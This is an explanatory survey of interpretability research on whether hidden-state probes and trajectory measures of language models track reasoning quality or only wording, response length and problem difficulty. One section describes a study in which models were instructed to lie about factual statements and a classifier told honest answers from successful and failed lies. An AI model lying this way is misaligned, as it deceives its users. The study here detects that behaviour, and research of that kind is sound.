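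The strongest evidence for a lexical explanation is that counts of words and short phrases matched the mean hidden states at identifying the correct one of two attempts at the same question. TF-IDF, which is based on those counts, ranked the correct attempt higher in 75% of 73 pairs, and the probe on the hidden states did so in 74%. In a larger group of 237 pairs, TF-IDF reached 76% and the probe 71%.

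This is probably because rushed responses begin differently. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt stated its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, which is close to chance. Rushing can be a sign of poor reasoning, but a probe that detects rushing won't detect a careful argument with one invalid step. The researcher ran these timing checks after seeing the main result. The same within-question test was inconclusive on grade-school mathematics.

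Format can be as useful as a probe for choosing among finished responses. In one test, a probe chose among four responses to each of 39 questions that had both right and wrong attempts. It picked a correct response 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. A selector that used only simple features, such as length and whether the response contained a final-answer line, picked a correct one 35 times. For most of the questions, the marking program could not extract an answer from at least one response, and avoiding those responses was often enough to pick a correct one. When every response had a readable answer, the probe picked correctly for 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector for 24, a difference too small to be reliable.

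### The lexical share for each label

Dividing the text-only classifier's margin over chance by that of the hidden states gives a rough lexical share. For operations on Qwen3-8B, this is 0.349/0.437, or 80%. The shares below use only classifiers based on word or phrase counts:

| Label | Lexical share |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation, three models | 76% to 90% |
| Correctness, across questions (first set) | 55% |
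| Correctness, within questions (second set) | About 100% |

These shares overlap because words and position carry some of the same information. For operations on Qwen3-8B, the share for words is 80% and the share for position alone would be 50%, which add up to 130%. We can't calculate a meaningful share for types of reasoning in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, because type and dataset never vary separately.

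Words therefore explain most of the operation signal, though probably not all of it. Estimates of how much of the correctness signal they explain range from about half to all of it, and come from one small model and one kind of logic puzzle. On current evidence, a probe that predicts correctness from mean hidden states needs to be compared with a text-only predictor on the same responses before it can be treated as a measure of reasoning.

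## Experiments that vary wording and logic separately

Text-only baselines such as those in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* can show how much of a signal words could explain. But correct and incorrect solutions usually differ in both wording and logic, so a correlation can't show which one shifts the hidden states. To find out, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant.

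### The two-by-two design

The argument "If the lamp is on, then the room is warm. The lamp is on. So the room is warm." is valid. Another argument can differ from it in wording, in validity, in both or in neither. The last two columns give the shift in hidden states, relative to this original, expected if the shift follows only wording or only validity.

| Wording | Logic | Example | If wording drives the shift | If validity drives it |
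|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Valid | The lamp is on. If the lamp is on, then the room is warm. So the room is warm. | Little or none | Little or none |
| Different | Valid | Whenever Ana sings, Ben leaves. Ana sings. Hence Ben leaves. | Large | Little or none |
| Same | Invalid | If the lamp is on, then the room is warm. The room is warm. So the lamp is on. | Little or none | Large |
| Different | Invalid | Whenever Ana sings, Ben leaves. Ben leaves. Hence Ana sings. | As large as for Ana's valid argument | As large as for the invalid lamp argument |

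The invalid lamp argument is the most useful comparison because it contains the same words as the original, each the same number of times. The part of the mean hidden state that depends on word counts therefore cancels, and any remaining shift comes from context. That shift could still reflect word order rather than validity, so the design also needs the first row, where the order changes but the argument stays valid. A model may respond to both wording and validity, and the design then shows which effect is larger.

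*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) used a related design. It built sets of four arguments about the same three things, one for each combination of valid or invalid and agreeing or disagreeing with common belief. The experiment measured the models' answers, not their hidden states.

### One-step arguments with matched words

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) comes closest to the full design. Its 10,720 one-step arguments combine 14 sentence templates with 48 sets of content, in both ordinary English and invented words. Each argument has a rule of the form "if A, then B" and a second premise that affirms or denies A or B. The argument is valid if the second premise affirms A or denies B, and invalid otherwise. In the basic if-then template, each valid argument has an invalid partner with identical word counts, as in the lamp example.

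Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B had to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, without writing any reasoning. Linear probes predicted validity from the hidden states almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. Since word counts can't separate the paired if-then arguments, the models must represent something about how the words are arranged.

Kean and Boix-Adsera then searched for the smallest set of directions that the models need for this task. At a chosen layer, they replaced every hidden state with the average state for neutral text plus the original state's component along a few directions. They adjusted these directions until the model's output probabilities matched its normal ones. Two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma.

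When only these directions were kept, the models averaged 96% to 99% accuracy on each of three test sets, which covered new content, new templates and invented words. Removing these directions lowered accuracy to chance (50% or 51%) but barely affected performance on factual questions, multiplication or word recall. This is good evidence that a model can judge a simple inference using a signal that doesn't depend on particular words.

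The signal may represent the model's verdict and not the logic behind it, because the search only tried to preserve the model's answer. At these middle layers, removing the directions did not affect factual questions with the same answer format, so the signal there isn't just a preference for writing "1" or "2". But in the last layer tested in Qwen, removing them reduced accuracy on those factual questions to zero and did not affect a version answered with A or B, so a direction found there would mostly describe which digit comes next.

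The verdict is confined to one or two dimensions out of thousands, so the angle between full mean hidden states can easily miss a change in validity, as in the earlier two-word example. These directions weren't enough for longer deductions, though. Keeping only these directions affected performance on PrOntoQA, a test with up to three steps of inference, and so did removing them.

Matching the words in valid and invalid arguments also doesn't guarantee that a difference in means captures only validity. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, crossed validity with plausibility in 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A valid syllogism can have a false conclusion, such as "some dogs are cats", if a premise is false. They took hidden states at the last token before the answer and computed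 two differences in means, one between arguments the model labeled valid and invalid, and the other between statements it labeled true and false.

The two directions overlapped, with average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, or angles of about 50 to 58 degrees. The models' answers also depended on whether the conclusion was plausible. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. A chain of thought raised that 61% to 93%.

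Part of the overlap could arise because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped arguments by the model's own verdicts, which already favour plausible conclusions. If the four combinations of validity and plausibility were equally common, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that 68% of the arguments it called valid would have plausible conclusions, against 33% of those it called invalid. But the similarity was also high for Qwen3-14B with a chain of thought, where the groups would be almost balanced. The overlap could also arise because "valid" and "true" both express approval. In either case, a shift along the validity direction could mean that a conclusion sounds right, even if it doesn't follow.

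### The same proof in different topics and languages

Zhou and colleagues tested longer arguments. They used GPT-5 to write 30 abstract proof outlines of 8 to 16 steps, then had it rewrite each outline for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One outline starts with "A implies B", and in its weather version, A is moisture converging over a city and B is thunderclouds developing. In the finance version, A and B concern a company's ability to pay interest.

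The models read each proof from the beginning. For every step, the researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states of its tokens, and they compared proofs using three quantities:

- Position is the mean hidden state y(t) of step t.
- Velocity is the change y(t+1) − y(t) from one step to the next.
- Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive positions. It equals 2 sin θ / ‖y(t+1) − y(t−1)‖, where θ is the angle between the two velocities.

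For the positions (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the velocities are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The path turns by 90 degrees and its ends are 1.41 apart, so the curvature is 2/1.41, or about 1.41. If all the distances doubled, the curvature would halve.

These are the average similarities for Qwen3-0.6B, using cosine similarity for position and velocity and correlation for curvature:

| Quantity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
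|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

In five other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, the position of the hidden states also depended mostly on language, while their velocity and curvature were most strongly linked to logic.

Even the 0.26 for position and logic probably comes mostly from language. Among the 80 versions of one outline, about 24% of pairs are in the same language. If those pairs have the typical same-language similarity of 0.85, they contribute 0.20 of the 0.26. The effect on velocity is real but small. A cosine similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, compared with 86 degrees for proofs on the same topic.

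If logic appears in the changes between steps but hardly in the positions, the direction of a raw mean is a poor way to detect it. The mean hidden state of a whole response is a weighted average of the step positions, so whatever dominates the positions will tend to dominate the mean. Averaging the velocities doesn't help much, because that average depends only on the first and last positions.

Zhou and colleagues' rewriting preserves sentence patterns as well as logic, so, contrary to their argument, similarity between versions with different topics and languages need not come from the underlying logic. A step that begins with "If" in the weather proof usually does so in the finance proof too, and both versions cite earlier steps by number, as in "from [1] and [5]". The German versions use equivalent phrases at the same steps. Moving from an if-then sentence to one with citations could therefore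 change the hidden states in a similar way whatever the logic.

The shuffled control doesn't rule out that the model recognized only sentence patterns. Putting the steps in random order lowered the same-logic similarity from 0.17 to 0.02 for velocity and from 0.53 to 0.02 for curvature, but it also moved the if-then sentences and citations. If each proof received its own random order, the similarity would have dropped even for such a model.

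The experiment tests logical form, not validity. The instructions to GPT-5 required coherent outlines, so the data contain different valid proofs but no deliberately invalid ones. The models read the proofs rather than writing them, and the paper states that its measures can't be related to the accuracy of a model's output. A flawed proof could keep the same sentence patterns as a sound one and even have nearly the same velocities.

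### Inserting a few words

Researchers can also add words associated with reasoning to text that contains no reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is its weight in the sum. Earlier studies had labelled some features "reasoning features" because they were more active on chains of thought than on other text.

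For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into 64-token web passages. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, depending on the combination, but this range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations listed in the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

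The researchers then examined 248 features that hadn't responded to inserted words. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to write non-reasoning text meant to activate each feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning in ways meant to turn the feature off. None of the features passed both tests. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a useful but imperfect feature could easily fail. Single words also have an unusually large effect on a passage's score, which is the highest activation at any token. By contrast, three inserted words make up less than 5% of a mean over 64 tokens, although they can also affect the states that follow. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many features. The result is strong evidence against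 trusting a feature just because its average activation differs between two kinds of text, but it doesn't show that mean hidden states contain only information about vocabulary.

Inserting a word while a model is writing has a more complicated effect, because the word can change everything that comes next. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in solutions by Olmo-3-7B, a model without instruction or reinforcement training. For each hidden state after the insertion, they found the ten most similar states from the model's training documents, measured by cosine similarity, and counted how many came from written-out reasoning.

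| Position of "Okay" | Similarity to reasoning text | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Not inserted | Baseline | 38% |
| Paragraph 1 or 2 | Rises and stays higher for the next 128 tokens | 69% to 71% |
| Paragraphs 3 to 6 | Rises briefly | 23% to 30% |

At every position, "Okay" initially moved the hidden states towards reasoning text. A score taken just after the word would therefore have risen in all cases, even though accuracy nearly doubled in some and fell below the baseline in others. A longer-lasting shift is a better sign of good reasoning, but it may only mean that the model has started to write careful, exploratory text.

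Other openings show that hidden states can resemble text about reasoning without the model solving the problem. Starting the response with "Problem" moved the states towards training text about how to reason, but accuracy was only 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed steps under the heading "Fine-grained rationale" but never calculated the answer.

The link between a word and good reasoning can also be arbitrary. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of Olmo's training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Starting responses with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% when the model was trained on the unedited data. A detector that relied on "okay" would miss the reasoning that "chicken" triggers in the retrained model.

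### Different wordings of one instruction

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence to the contrary in *Representations in Motion*. They asked models whether factual statements were true, using a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the question) that told the models either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false statements under each prompt, then measured the cosine similarity of the two resulting directions.

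In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were nearly parallel in early layers. They began to separate around layer 9, passed through a right angle and ended up almost opposite. This happened across 156 differently worded instructions to lie. A similar rotation appeared when a model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. The specific words of the instruction therefore can't explain the rotation, although all 156 instructions have the same meaning and may share some vocabulary.

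The late reversal may occur simply because the model's answers reverse. An honest model answers "True" to a true statement, while a lying model answers "False", and the researchers kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction. Late hidden states help determine the next token, so the direction from false to true statements should reverse when the answers do. The paper's control result is harder to explain this way. When the model was wrong because it didn't know the facts, its answers also contradicted the truth, but the states formed curved groups and didn't reverse cleanly.

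Yang and colleagues also traced individual responses through the layers and trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. Its accuracy was 90%, falling to 77% on instructions it hadn't seen, compared with 33% by chance. The drop suggests that the classifier relied partly on the wording, but most of its advantage over chance remained.

A separate result is more relevant to reasoning quality. Failed lies looked like successful ones along the direction from honest to lying responses. The direction reflected what the model was instructed to do, whether or not it succeeded. A direction for "solving a mathematics problem" could likewise look identical in good and bad solutions. The rotation shows that shifts in direction can be more than lexical, but the property that stays constant across wordings here is the task.

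### Changes between layers instead of states

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues use the changes in hidden states between layers, instead of the hidden states themselves, to reduce the influence of words. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, uses these changes for all tokens and layers to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained it on one question-answering dataset and tested it on eight others.

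The table gives average accuracy on those other datasets for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives results for the same kind of recurrent network applied to the original hidden states.

| Training dataset | Linear probe, one layer | Network on states | Network on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

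Averaged over the three rows, the network on changes beats the linear probe by 8.6 points, and the network on unmodified states beats it by 7.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a more powerful classifier with access to every layer and token.

The toxicity test separates words from meaning more directly. The researchers trained classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts and tested them on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text designed to defeat keyword detection. On ToxiGen, the network given changes in hidden states beat the one given the states themselves for three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and lost by 1.2 points for the fourth. On the standard RealToxicityPrompts test, the network given the states was better for all four models, by 2.4 to 9.4 points. We would expect this pattern if subtraction removed some vocabulary that helps on familiar text but not elsewhere.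 But the benefit on new text was small, and detecting toxicity doesn't test reasoning.

Averaging also discarded useful information. When Damirchi and colleagues processed each change separately and averaged the results, accuracy on the other datasets was 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than when the network read the changes in order. Simple scores for the size of the changes and the sharpness of the turns didn't consistently predict correct answers, and averaging the hidden states over tokens made the scores worse predictors.

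None of these tests holds wording fixed while changing the logic. Correct and incorrect answer options contain different words, and good performance on a new dataset could come from lexical patterns that the datasets share.

### Missing combinations

Three of the experiments come closest to the two-by-two design, and they cover different parts of it:

| | Kean and Boix-Adsera | Zhou and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
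|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording, valid | One step | 8 to 16 steps | Paraphrases, validity not checked |
| Same wording, invalid | One step | No | No |
| Different wording, invalid | One step | No | No |
| Averages hidden states over tokens | No | Yes, within each step | No |
| Model writes the reasoning itself | No | No | No |

For multi-step reasoning, there is no data on invalid solutions in either the original or the paraphrased wording. A researcher could create invalid solutions by swapping two quantities in correct ones so that a step no longer follows, which leaves the word counts unchanged, and then paraphrase both the correct and the flawed solutions. The researcher could then run the model on all four versions and compare the angle between the mean hidden states with the difference between those means.

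Filling the cells with reasoning that a model writes itself is much harder. Once a researcher edits a solution, it is no longer the model's own, and a model may not process an error it reads in the same way as one it makes. Researchers can instead sample many attempts at the same problem and look for sound and flawed ones that use nearly the same words. Such pairs may be rare, because a model that makes a mistake early usually writes different numbers and sentences afterwards.

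## Response length and problem difficulty as rival explanations

Correct and incorrect solutions would tend to differ in length and in the difficulty of the problems they address even if they used the same vocabulary. A measure that varies with either length or difficulty can therefore predict which answers are correct without reflecting how well the model reasoned.

### How well length alone predicts correctness

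In open-ended mathematics, token count is a strong predictor. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems from eight models, counting Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes separately. On MATH-500, ranking responses from shortest to longest gave AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929. The highest was for Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, so the effect isn't limited to models that write very long chains of thought. Length predicted less well on multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs of 0.521 to 0.798.

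In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

Length can also make word counts look more informative than they are. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi regressed out response length, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Length has less effect on a mean hidden state, which depends on each word's share of the response rather than its total count. But dividing the hedge count by length also lowered its AUROC, from 0.815 to 0.611.

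Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove the effect of length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes a test in which two small DeepSeek models attempted each of 150 problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, the wrong ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other.

How researchers grade answers can add to the problem. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that AUROC rankings become distorted when both the signal and the measure of correctness depend on length. Checking for an exact match with the reference answer mostly avoids this, except when a token limit cuts off long responses before they reach an answer.

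Longer responses can also be a consequence of bad reasoning. A model that makes a reasoning error may write more because it is stuck. In such cases, correcting for length removes part of the signal that researchers want to find.

### Why longer paths look less direct

Some trajectory measures depend on length even when the movement is completely random. Suppose a path has n steps v₁ to vₙ, each of length s, in independent random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the dot product of two different steps is close to zero. The total displacement is D = v₁ + … + vₙ, which gives

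D · D ≈ n·s², so ‖D‖ ≈ s·√n

vᵢ · D ≈ vᵢ · vᵢ = s²

cosine similarity of vᵢ and D ≈ s² / (s · s·√n) = 1/√n

In a random path of n steps, each of length s, the average cosine similarity between a step and the total displacement is about 1/√n, which gives 0.5 for 4 steps and 0.25 for 16. Directness, the length of the displacement divided by the distance travelled, is also s·√n / (n·s) = 1/√n. Both measures therefore fall as a random path gets longer, even though the steps themselves have not changed.

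This directly affects the Latent-Trajectory signals of Vilas and colleagues, since Aligned Change is the average cosine similarity between each update and the total drift. With segments of 500 tokens, a trace of 2,500 tokens has 4 updates and a trace of 8,500 tokens has 16. If the updates were random steps of length s, the signals would be:

| Signal | 2,500 tokens | 8,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned Change | 0.50 | 0.25 |
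| Net Change | 0.40s | 0.24s |
| Cumulative Change | 4s | 16s |

The shorter trace has higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change, the pattern Vilas and colleagues found in correct traces. They divide Net Change by the number of segments to control for length. But the displacement of a random walk grows only with the square root of that number, so their division overcorrects and again favours short traces. Displacement in *Beyond Scalars* has the same problem.

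If the segment means fluctuated around a fixed average, the effect would be stronger. Only the first and last updates would then share a state with the overall drift, so Aligned Change would fall as 1/n, from 0.25 for 4 updates to 0.06 for 16.

Real traces aren't random walks, so this doesn't show that the Latent-Trajectory signals contain nothing else. But the signals' AUROCs are no higher than length alone can produce. They reached at most 0.744 on GPQA and 0.947 on AIME, while Althoubi's AUROCs for length reached 0.798 on multiple-choice questions and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. Vilas and colleagues' main AUROC baselines were layer measures and output probabilities and did not include token count.

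StALT averages the jumps between neighbouring tokens, so random movement would not make it fall with length. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* also compared Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal, although the length groups were coarse and responses of equal length can still come from problems of different difficulty. In the same tests, Chain-of-Embedding did worse than chance on all three Qwen3 models, with AUROCs of 0.29 to 0.44, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 for token count.

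### Geometry after correcting for length

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* measures how trajectories change with difficulty once length is accounted for. The researchers used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models with a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

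chance that model j solves problem i = 1 / (1 + e^(bᵢ − θⱼ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the problem's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The estimates correlated moderately with existing difficulty labels, at 0.42 to 0.56.

The researchers then computed the directness of hidden-state trajectories for six reasoning models and their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts. For each model and layer, they fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of response length, then subtracted the prediction from the measured value. If the line predicts 0.10 for a response whose directness is 0.12, the corrected value is +0.02.

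Before the correction, harder problems had much less direct trajectories. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. These are the medians after the correction:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

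The paper describes this as a reversal in all three domains. That description fits programming and satisfiability, but in mathematics the correlation mostly disappears. Reasoning models differ clearly from their counterparts only in programming.

The results depend heavily on how length is corrected for. A correction based on 1/√length, the form a random walk would follow, agreed closely with the main one. Another correction fitted the logarithm of directness to the logarithm of length, which can match both a random walk and fluctuation around a fixed average. The correlations it produced had essentially no rank agreement (−0.003) with those from the main correction. Matching responses by length gave a rank agreement of −0.62. The researchers report that the gap between reasoning models and their counterparts on programming problems survived all four corrections, but its size varied. They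 also measured how unevenly the trajectories bend, which they consider more robust. Yet for reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between that measure and difficulty ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections.

These correlations are with difficulty rather than correctness, and the researchers caution that they don't directly measure reasoning quality. In programming, the correlation was +0.40 among correct responses and +0.10 among incorrect ones, so which answers were right doesn't fully explain it. Steering along a difficulty direction did not change the relationship consistently. The positive sign fits poorly with the idea that direct paths indicate good reasoning, because if corrected directness tracked only difficulty, the most direct programming trajectories would come from the hardest problems, where models fail most often.

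Length also affects effective dimension, which Masoomi and colleagues used to tell easy problems from hard ones. For reasoning models, after correcting for length, the correlation between effective dimension and difficulty (at the 90% level) fell from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming problems and from +0.58 to zero on satisfiability problems.

For the model with the most attempts per problem, about 80% of the variation in directness was between problems, and about 20% was between attempts at the same problem. This makes problem difficulty a serious rival explanation, even after correcting for length.

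### Splitting the AUROC by problem

If a dataset has several attempts at each problem, some of the pairs behind an AUROC come from a single problem and others from two different ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds:

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-problem AUROC)

where λ is the fraction of pairs in which both responses are to the same problem.

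Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the easy one 9 times and the hard one once. The 10 correct and 10 incorrect responses form 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Suppose also that a score depends only on the problem, with every attempt at the easy one scoring 1 and every attempt at the hard one scoring 0.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | Pairs | Result |
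|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | Ranked correctly |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | Ranked wrongly |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each problem it is exactly 0.5, because all attempts at the same problem get the same score. In the formula, λ is 0.18 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

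Many studies collect only one response per problem, so λ is zero and the AUROC compares only responses to different problems. Even a high AUROC therefore can't show on its own whether a signal reflects the attempt or the problem.

Bulut estimated how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using public data from DeepSeek-R1 with about 192,000 responses to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each response by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This proxy ignores the response itself, and for 92% of the problems it was based on only one other attempt, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873. It reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted 256 times each. Bulut puts published results for hidden-state probes at 0.79 to 0.95. The proxy isn't a practical alternative because it requires the results of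 other attempts, but it shows that a predictor can reach an AUROC in this range without any information about the reasoning.

### What early hidden states add to difficulty

Bulut also reconstructed an earlier positive result, in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of a response. The data were 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the original 0.84. Within problems, it scored 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem test used all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with a good mix of successes and failures. These problems accounted for 94% of the failures in the dataset.

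The within-problem result stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The pooled AUROC dropped quickly, to 0.586 at token 16 and roughly 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut interprets this as an echo of the prompt, meaning that the hidden states carry a lot of information about the problem at the start of a response, but this information becomes harder to read as the model writes.

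A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weak signal within problems, so Bulut ran two further checks after seeing the main results. The first subtracted each problem's average state before training. The within-problem AUROC rose to 0.556 at token 32 but was only 0.52 to 0.54 at later positions. For the second, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems and found a clear early signal in three, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without working through the problem. This resembles the rushed responses in the logic-puzzle study of looped models and reverses the usual pattern, in which longer responses are more often wrong.

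In a separate experiment, Bulut tested whether internal signals improve on a prediction from the question alone. Bulut preregistered the analysis before looking at the test results. The baseline used the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features, along with which of two small models was answering. Bulut then added fifteen features from the first 512 tokens, some describing the geometry of last-layer hidden states and others the model's output probabilities. The AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 before rounding (interval −0.054 to +0.167).

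This interval includes both zero and gains large enough to be useful, so the test did not detect an effect but could have missed a useful one. The test set had only 17 problems, and both models were small (3 to 4 billion parameters, judging by their names). None of the fifteen features was the direction of a mean hidden state over a whole response. The within-problem reconstruction gives much tighter bounds, but it covers only one model, mathematics and the first 512 tokens.

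Another of Bulut's experiments suggests why early signals may be weak. Bulut continued each partial solution eight times under a fixed token budget. Of 148 uncertain cases, 55 reached the right answer in three to five of the eight attempts. The hidden states up to the point of continuation are the same in every attempt, so they can't predict which attempts will succeed. Hidden states could therefore give a weak signal early and still reflect reasoning quality later, once the outcome is more settled.

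### Comparing attempts at one question

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar early collapse and a much stronger late signal. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their early predictor was a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from the average hidden state of four tokens about 15% of the way through each response.

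The paper's own method, PAIR, averages the hidden states of the four tokens before the end of each reasoning step. It matches steps by relative progress, so the last step of a short solution lines up with the last step of a long one. It then learns a direction that ranks correct attempts above incorrect attempts at the same question. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models, with PAIR measured at the end of the solution.

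| Benchmark | Early, across questions | Early, within questions | PAIR, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Most of the early signal disappears when responses to the same question are compared, although for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K the signal fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. He and colleagues also stopped responses early and made the models answer immediately. At the earliest positions, the models almost never answered correctly, even though a classifier could already predict which full responses would succeed. The classifier can't have been detecting a finished solution, so it was more likely using information about the question.

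The late results are some of the best evidence that averaged hidden states carry information about the attempt itself, because difficulty can't produce them. But much of this information may concern only the answer. A classifier that used the state just before the answer, without within-question training, averaged 0.61 on GSM8K and 0.77 on each of the other two benchmarks. Like Sun and colleagues' late-step classifier, it could be classifying the finished answer rather than the steps.

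Length could also explain the signal. Matching steps by relative progress lines up long and short solutions, but a solution's last state can still reflect its length. Format is another possible explanation, since He and colleagues counted responses with no readable answer as incorrect. Testing PAIR on attempts of similar length, all with readable answers, would show how much of the signal length and format explain.

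### A signal that exists before the attempt

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B's first solution to a programming task will pass its tests. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Its AUROC over 444 tasks was 0.881. Regressing out prompt length lowered this only to 0.842, and prompt length alone scored 0.657.

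The probe clearly detects more than prompt length. But the state it reads is the same for every attempt at a task, so its within-problem AUROC would be exactly 0.5, like the score's in the two-problem example. We can use the probe to estimate how likely the model is to solve a task, and so decide when to call on a stronger model, but not to judge whether a particular solution is well reasoned.

Removing prompt length leaves other differences between tasks in place. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, with one attempt at each, so difficulty could explain all of the remaining 0.842. Response length could contribute too, because the researcher limited each solution to 1,024 tokens. Any task that needs a longer solution fails automatically, so a probe that predicts solution length would also predict those failures.

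### Finding the step where a solution fails

A good measure of reasoning quality should respond when one bad step ruins a promising solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They cut incorrect solutions at many points and had the model continue several times from each. If continuations reached the right answer fairly often up to some step but almost never afterwards, they treated that step as the point of failure. They classed a problem as beyond the model's ability if the model almost never solved it from the beginning.

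Their probe for final correctness used one hidden state from each step of a solution. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work. The improvement was statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

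For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the incorrect solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. Problem difficulty does not explain these errors well. A probe that mainly recognized hard problems should have given low scores to solutions for problems beyond the model's ability, but this probe misjudged those about as often as the solutions ruined by one step. It may be responding to how settled the final answer is, since a model that has committed to a wrong answer is unlikely to correct it.

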